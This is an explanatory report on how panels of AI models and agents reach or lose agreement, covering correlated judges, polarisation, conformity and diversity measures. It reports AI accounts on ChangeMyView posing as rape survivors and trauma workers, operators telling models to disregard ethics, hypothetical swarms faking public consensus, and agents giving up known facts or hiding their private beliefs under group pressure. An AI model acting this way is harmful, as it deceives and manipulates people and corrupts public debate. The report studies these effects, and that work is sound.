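Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, together provided only about as much independent information as two votes. In the formula for the effective number of independent opinions, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges.

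A tally still has some use. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that agreement weakly predicts correctness. Combining models also protects people who don't know which one to trust. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), a council that merged three models' answers scored 6 to 8 points higher than two of its members working alone, but not clearly higher than the third, Claude.

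When a question depends on values, such as whether a city should tax second homes, a 4–1 vote shows which of the user's options these models tend to favour, not which one is right. The user can also reword the question or swap models until the majority gives the answer they want, which makes it easy for confirmation bias to affect the result. Votes cast before a debate are more informative than those cast afterwards for people who want independent opinions, because models that read each other's answers may converge. The written reasons may be more useful than either set of votes, if the user checks them.

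There seems to be no published study of how Roundtable's tally affects its users. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other systems. In a small study, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), people saw several answers from a language model to the same question. One participant liked having ten outputs for "a little bit more confirmation", although repeated answers from one model are about the least independent evidence available.

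In the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, people became more confident when three AI advisers agreed and less confident when the advisers split two to one. The drop in confidence is reasonable, because a 2–1 vote is only as informative as one adviser's answer, even if all three are independent. The rise after unanimous advice is justified only to the extent that the advisers make different mistakes. In a second study with 88 new participants, they gave the advisers photographs, names and a conversational tone. This made no significant difference to accuracy or to how much people relied on the advice, so removing such features may not make users more careful.

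### Hidden accounts on ChangeMyView

On the forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes or seriously challenges their view, they award it a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts, as Willison recounts in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, but nobody on the forum knew an AI had written them.

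According to 404 Media, the AI accounts used invented identities in some comments, claiming to be rape survivors, to work with trauma patients, or to be Black people who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Ho (2025) reported that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and that its moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. The moderators then told the forum's 3.8 million members about it.

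The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder, or about one for every 13 comments. PC Gamer relayed the claim that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That ratio is hard to interpret because the researchers produced every AI comment to persuade, while human comments on the forum include jokes, hurried replies and late comments that the original poster may never read. A fair comparison would randomly assign posts to an AI or to a human making an equal effort to persuade.

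The deltas show that hidden AI comments can persuade some people who have asked for counterarguments. They don't show how much the deception contributed, because there was no matching set of comments openly written by an AI. A reader who changes their mind after hearing from a supposed trauma worker may be responding sensibly to what looks like first-hand testimony. The figures also count each comment separately, so they can't show whether several hidden accounts in agreement would have been more persuasive than one.

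Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reported that the moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". They objected to its method, not to all research on persuasion. 404 Media's first report noted that they considered an OpenAI experiment acceptable because it had used an offline archive of the forum, so no member unknowingly took part. Another objection concerned the instructions to the models, which, according to iAfrica, told them to disregard ethical concerns on the false premise that users had consented.

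The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that it was investigating how the team had conducted the research and that the results would not be published. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim about persuasiveness against a published analysis.

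### Imitating public agreement

The Zurich team used its accounts to study whether AI could change minds, but a political campaign could use similar accounts to make an opinion look popular. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of "swarms" of AI agents that keep lasting identities and pursue a shared goal while varying their wording. These agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They could post the same message in many communities and like each other's posts until readers believed most people agreed with it.

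Readers of hidden AI accounts believe they are hearing from other people, as the students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment did. A swarm of these accounts could therefore exert both normative and informational influence. The accounts would look like a crowd whose disapproval matters and like many independent witnesses, even though one operator had chosen the position they all support.

The warning is based on evidence about separate parts of the process. Single chatbots have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies, and groups of AI agents have developed shared norms in simulations. Schroeder and colleagues also cite deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and a pro-Kremlin network that duplicated articles across hundreds of sites, apparently so that AI models would learn from them. None of this evidence measures a swarm's effect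 on people's opinions, and Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional.

They also cite a well-studied operation from 2016, in which Russia's Internet Research Agency used human-run accounts to spread political messages on Twitter. It seems to have achieved little, since one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that human operators face. But cheaper posts achieve little if the same small group reads them. A swarm would have to reach other people. They expect it to do so by mapping social networks and joining vulnerable communities, though this has not been observed.

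It is also unclear how many swarms exist. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa, concludes that the components are emerging but that fully autonomous swarms "are not yet proven to be widely deployed". It distinguishes these swarms from older botnets and from sets of false identities that people still direct. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that bots produce about 20 per cent of online conversation about global events, but that figure covers automated accounts in general, not just swarms. Successful swarms would be hard to detect, so the lack of proof doesn't rule them out, but it does mean that nobody can yet say how much public agreement they have faked.

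Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms look for suspicious coordination and let users label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm. If swarm accounts were rare, even a fairly accurate detector would wrongly flag many real people. For example, if 20 of 1,000 accounts belonged to a swarm, a detector that caught 18 of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other 980 would flag 67 accounts, 49 of which belonged to real people. One commenter in Yu and colleagues' study, who had been mistaken for a bot, wrote, "It kind of hurt." Asking everyone to prove that they are human would also cause problems, since many people have no identity documents and some dissidents are safe only while anonymous.

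Labelling each account as artificial would have told ChangeMyView's members what they most needed to know. For a group of accounts, a useful label would also identify which ones share an operator, because ten accounts marked "AI" could belong to ten people with different views or to one campaign whose operator arranged their agreement.

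## Whether AI agents keep different opinions when they talk to each other

AI agents can end up agreeing even when no operator has arranged it. This is a problem for argumentative designs, which need a participant to keep defending the other side while there are still good reasons for it. Researchers have studied how long disagreement lasts by letting agents talk to each other, mostly using small or older models and almost never including a human. Their results describe the panel a user would meet, but don't show how it would affect the user's opinion.

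### Two camps or one

Researchers first worried that agents would polarise. Ohagi (2024), in *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, gave 100 agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 different opinions on whether AI should have human rights. In each of ten turns, every agent read the opinions of five others and then restated its own. The higher a setting called α, the more likely an agent was to read opinions close to its own. When α was 0.5, an agent that mildly opposed rights was about 3.4 times as likely to read a given strong opponent as a given strong supporter, and this rose to 15 times when α was 1.

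Under the stronger setting, an average of 55 GPT-4 agents ended completely opposed to rights and 45 completely in favour. Under the weaker setting, 99 ended completely opposed. On whether master's students should go on to a doctorate, however, GPT-4 agents split into two camps under both settings in English, and all became neutral in Japanese.

The stronger setting showed each agent more extreme versions of its own opinion, so much of the polarisation came from the experiment's design. On a typical panel, every agent reads every message, which is closer to the weaker setting, where agents converged more often.

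In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026) let 1,000 agents choose whom to talk to. The share of neutral agents fell from 40 per cent to 22.5 per cent on party allegiance, 5.1 per cent on an abortion ban and 0.4 per cent on gun control. The agents increasingly talked to others in their own camp, but their instructions also told them to persuade whomever they contacted, which would itself discourage neutrality.

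Piao and colleagues first found that the left-leaning camp ended up larger. To find out why, they paired agents that shared an opinion. After one exchange, some right-leaning agents had switched to the left, but none had switched the other way. When the agents had to check their own messages and opinions for consistency, the two camps became about equal in size, though the network still polarised.

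### Drift from an assigned opinion

A designer can't assume that an agent will defend an opinion when told to. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) tested this with nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. They told two agents to argue strongly for the same liberal or conservative position on an American political topic, then had them exchange 20 messages. They ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, position and topic, across eight topics.

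On every topic, conservative agents began defending the liberal position even though no agent faced an opponent. Liberal agents moved the other way much less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to play conservatives. Larger groups did not prevent the drift. With the model Mixtral, conservative agents drifted in 92 per cent of conversations about climate change between two agents, 96 per cent with five agents and 86 per cent with ten.

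When Coppolillo and colleagues gave the same kinds of agents a one-off questionnaire instead, most models answered in line with their assigned opinion. That suggests a designer could test each persona alone, find nothing wrong and still get a lopsided panel. But the study exaggerates the contrast because it compares the average of ten questionnaire answers with the largest deviation in each conversation. If the language model that judged the messages put 5 per cent of them on the wrong side, about 64 per cent of 20-message conversations would contain at least one apparent reversal.

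A second judging model detected drift in 30 per cent of the liberal conversations about climate change, while the first had detected none. Both detected it in more than 90 per cent of the conservative ones, so the direction of the drift looks more reliable than its exact size. The program also updated each agent's instructions to match the opinion the judge detected in that agent's latest message. One lukewarm message could therefore weaken an agent's assigned opinion for the rest of the conversation, so a panel with fixed instructions might drift less.

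Political lean is probably only part of the cause. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026), 50 agents running on Llama 3.2 read each other's opinions for ten rounds. Most started near the middle of a scale from −2 to +2, and up to ten kept a fixed opinion of +2. With ten fixed agents, the others moved between 1.49 and 1.92 points toward them. With no fixed agents, they still moved between 0.66 and 0.78 points toward "agree" on three of the four topics: vaccine mandates, stricter immigration rules and strong action on climate change. These positions do not belong to one political side, so the agents may have tended to agree with whatever proposal was under discussion.

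Berjawi and colleagues also found that the moderate agents adopted the fixed agents' wording, even in runs where their ratings moved less. The agents on a panel can therefore start to sound alike before a count of their opinions changes.

### Yielding to a majority

Agents also give up correct answers under pressure from other agents. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested 11 models on reasoning questions after six other agents had all given a wrong answer. The five largest models they highlighted gave up an average of 23.5 per cent of the answers they had got right alone. Llama 3.1 405B gave up 10 per cent, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B gave up 95 per cent.

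The models could also turn against a group. When the six agents had been wrong in earlier rounds but were now right, the same five models wrongly answered 47 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly alone. Such blind opposition would add disagreement to a panel without making that disagreement better founded.

How much an agent yields also depends on what it is told about the others. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had 12 open-weight models answer questions after seven others had given the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models adopted that answer in 13.3 per cent of cases. The figure was 16.7 per cent when the seven belonged to the model's own group and 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another. The labels could be "AI assistant", the name of a model family or an arbitrary colour, and the effect appeared even with colours.

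The effect is modest compared with the one Deutsch and Gerard found when they told students that they belonged to a team, but it complicates efforts to build dissent into a group. A correct ally from the majority's group made no difference. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's group and the ally did not, the model followed the majority even more often, in 21.4 per cent of cases. Introducing the lone dissenter as an outsider could therefore strengthen the consensus.

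Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut conformity from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent when there were no labels, and removed most of the group effects. Designers can do this easily. The questions all had correct answers, so the result may not apply to disputes about values.

### Agreement that the transcript hides

A transcript can make a group of agents look more divided than it is. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, put ten agents in a chat about one factual question for 16 rounds and planted up to three that kept repeating a false answer. The question might be who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, with the planted agents insisting it was Muriel Spark instead of John Wyndham. After each round, the researchers privately asked each ordinary agent the question in a separate call.

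With no planted agents, 0.6 per cent of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One planted agent raised this to 44.8 per cent, and three raised it to 60.5 per cent. With three, the ordinary agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6 per cent of their turns but openly endorsed it in only 19.7 per cent. In the other turns, they mostly hedged or talked about something else. Agents that still gave the right answer in private openly rejected the false one only 61.9 per cent of the time.

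"Private" here means only that other agents can't see the answer. A private answer might just summarise the chat, so Huang and colleagues also asked the agents for their own view, and 86.4 per cent of the false answers remained. Most earlier studies found the opposite gap, with agents agreeing in public but keeping their own answer in private. A designer can't know in advance which gap a panel will have, so they have to collect both public and private answers.

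Some of this yielding is defensible, because an agent that knows little about an obscure novel may be right to defer to confident witnesses. But the models also yielded on facts they knew. On one set of questions, Tencent's Hy3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85 per cent of the facts beforehand. With three planted agents, Hy3 gave up 25 per cent of the facts it knew and GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80 per cent.

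The false answer also spread quickly. In five of the six models, half of the eventual damage had occurred after a single round. An agent's chance of switching in a given round was 9 per cent when no other ordinary agent had switched, and 66 per cent when at least five had. Part of that difference may be due to the questions, since many agents will switch at once when few of them know the answer well.

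### One slanted question reaches every agent

A user's question can mislead a panel even without a planted agent. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, use the example of MSG, a flavour enhancer that many people wrongly believe is harmful in small amounts. A user who has heard the rumour asks what health risks MSG has been scientifically proven to cause. Every agent receives this question in its prompt and runs on the same model, so the wording pushes them all toward listing harms. The agents then read one another's lists, which look like confirmation, and the panel adopts the user's assumption in a final vote.

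Kim and Torr describe the first step with a formula. Let *x* be the question, *z* an answer and θ a hidden way of understanding the task, such as "review the evidence" or "list the dangers". The probability of an answer is then

*P*(*z* | *x*) = ∫ *P*(*z* | *x*, θ) *P*(θ | *x*) *d*θ

The slanted wording changes *P*(θ | *x*), the weight on each way of understanding the task. Suppose the model can understand the task in only two ways, as reviewing the evidence or as listing dangers, and that it answers correctly 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. If a neutral question puts 70 per cent of the weight on reviewing, the chance of a correct answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If a slanted question cuts that weight to 20 per cent, the chance falls to 0.34.

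A vote then makes things worse. Even if five agents answer separately and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, the majority is right 82 per cent of the time after the neutral question and only 22 per cent after the slanted one. Voting helps when each agent is more likely to be right than wrong, but one loaded word in the question can make all five more likely to be wrong.

Kim and Torr tested debates of four agents over two rounds with three small models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the percentages of correct answers were:

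| Model | One agent, neutral question | One agent, negative slant | Debate, neutral question | Debate, negative slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 27 | 21 | 30 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 64 | 52 | 61 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 | 33 | 28 |

The slant lowered scores for Phi and Mistral by about twice as many points in a debate as it did for a single agent. For Llama the drop was about the same in both cases, and its debates scored badly with either wording. These figures are rough. Eleven of the 12 debate scores published for this test are exact fractions of 99, which suggests that the debates covered about 99 of its 817 questions. Each score would then have a margin of error of up to 10 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the slant made little difference, and debate raised the scores of Phi and Mistral by 11 to 13 points with the same slant. So debate does not always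 repeat a slant, but it offers little protection when the wording suggests a familiar myth.

Kim and Torr propose a remedy called MoLaCE. It creates several versions of one model by shifting the model's internal activity different distances toward or away from the question's slant, then mixes their outputs. It raised Mistral's score on the slanted TruthfulQA questions from 52 to 79 per cent. A designer without access to a model's internals could have a separate program rewrite the question neutrally before any agent sees it, or give opposite wordings to different agents.

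### Who speaks first

When agents take turns, the speaking order also affects how much influence each one has. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds, using ten pairings of models. When the two models had disagreed beforehand and the group chose one of their answers, it chose the stronger model's in 79.8 per cent of cases if that model spoke first and 58.8 per cent if it spoke last. The group's accuracy fell from 68.8 to 66.4 per cent.

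Only the first message in such a discussion is independent, since every other agent has read earlier messages before answering. When Xu and colleagues told the stronger model to be less agreeable, it regained nearly half of the influence it had lost by speaking last, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Telling it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. The usual instruction to be polite and open to others may therefore reduce the influence of the agent with the best argument.

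Moving an agent to the end of the list can also bias the group. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which agents wrote their opinions separately and then read them all together, and the opinions listed later had more influence. Designers can reduce both effects by collecting every agent's first answer before any agent reads the others, and by changing the order each round.

### How five opinions can become one

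These effects can combine on a single panel. In this invented example, a user asks, "Why is the council wasting £4 million on a new library?" The agents speak in the order shown, and each reads everything said before its turn.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna, accountant | "Four million for a building that's half empty by three o'clock." | "Owen's right about the parking too. Just repair the old one." | "Repair it." |
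| Owen, shopkeeper | "And we'd lose forty parking spaces." | "Repair it, and spend the rest on the high street." | "Same as Hanna." |
| Luis, student | "I'd use it every day. I share a bedroom with two brothers." | "I'd still like a new one, but it is a lot of money." | "A repaired one would do." |
| Greta, parent | "The children's room floods every winter. Build it." | "If a repair stops the flooding, I could live with that." | "Fine, repair." |
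| Priya, librarian | "The repair quote was £3 million. Build the new one." | "I understand the worry about cost." | "It sounds as if we've settled on a repair." |

The panel started three to two in favour of building and ended unanimously against, although no new facts appeared after the first round. The word "wasting" turned the discussion to cost, and the two agents who took that up happened to speak first. Nobody answered Priya, whose quote means that a repair would save only £1 million. A user who reads the last round sees five people with different jobs agreeing, and has no reason to look back for her quote.

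### One agent asked for several answers

If talking together erodes differences, a single agent might offer more variety. In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026) note that earlier comparisons had usually given varied roles to the group but not to the single agent. They gave the same list of perspectives to three arrangements: one agent that wrote an answer for every perspective in a single pass, several agents that answered in turn, and several agents that answered in parallel without seeing each other's work until the next round. They used 300 open-ended questions, such as what would happen if humans never needed sleep.

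They measured variety with the Vendi score. A program first scores the similarity of every pair of answers and arranges the scores in a matrix. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score works like an effective number of different answers. Two answers with similarity *s* have scaled eigenvalues of (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The score is therefore 2 when they have nothing in common, 1 when they are identical and about 1.38 when *s* is 0.8.

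With eight perspectives, the highest possible score is 8. After four rounds, the averages with one of the three similarity measures were:

| Model | One agent, single pass | Agents in turn | Agents in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.71 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.52 | 3.81 | 3.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.15 | 4.21 | 4.18 |

The single pass won almost every comparison, and the groups cost 4.5 to 5.7 times as much to run at this size. Cui and colleagues suggest that an agent writing a list can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it, while agents in parallel can't. The variety did not seem to come from nonsensical answers, since an automatic check of about 210,000 answers from the single-pass and parallel arrangements flagged only 74 for logical errors, most of them from agents in parallel.

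This result is very useful to a designer who wants a broad list of considerations. One agent could give the library user all five opening arguments at once, without the later rounds in which they disappeared. A single agent also couldn't outnumber the user, as a group can.

Separate agents are better suited to polling a model, or to testing one argument against another, than to filling a list. The experiment tested neither of those uses. Its agents were looking for new ideas and had no opponent to answer, and two answers can differ in meaning while supporting the same side. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so the experiment could not show what different models, or agents with different documents, would add. When polling a model, overlap between answers can be useful. If eight agents answer separately and six mention the flooding, that shows how strongly the model tends to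 raise that point. One agent told to write eight different answers will vary them regardless of that tendency.

### What to measure before calling a panel diverse

A designer should first check whether the agents differ from each other more than each agent's own answer changes when the user rewords the question. The designer can put both wordings to each agent alone, before any discussion, and place the answers on a scale from −2 (repair the library) to +2 (build a new one). Suppose the answers to the question about "wasting" money are −1.5, −1.5, −1, −1 and −1. When the user asks why the council has waited so long to build, the same agents answer 1, 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The agents differ by at most half a point within each wording, but the change of wording moves every agent by at least two points, so the user would hear more disagreement by asking one agent both questions than by asking all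 five agents the same question.

If the panel passes that test, the designer can measure how much of its disagreement survives. Suppose that answers in the same position count as identical and answers in different positions as completely different. The eigenvalues in the Vendi score then become the shares *p*ᵢ of agents in each position, which gives the effective number of positions:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

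For the library panel, *D* is 1.96 when the agents split three to two and 1 when they are unanimous. The designer should calculate it after every round, once from what the agents say and once from their private answers. If *D* falls only in the private answers, the agents are voicing disagreement they no longer hold. A fall only in what they say means that some agents are withholding objections the user needs to hear.

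*D* can fall for good reasons. If Hanna had discovered that Priya's repair quote was for a different building, Priya should have changed her mind. A panel whose agents can never concede would score well even though it argued badly. To find out why agents change their minds, a designer can repeat the discussion in two versions. In one, the agents see only how many others hold each position. In the other, they see the reasons without names or totals. If the totals change their minds about as much as the reasons do, the panel is conforming. Repeating both versions with each agent speaking first in turn would show how much the results depend on speaking order.

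The reasons matter more to the user than the positions. Someone other than the designer should list the distinct reasons from the first round and check whether the panel answered each one, kept it or dropped it without comment. The same person should then compare the panel's reasons with a list of equal length that one agent wrote in a single pass. If the panel offers no greater number of sound reasons and no better replies to objections, the additional agents have not improved the result.
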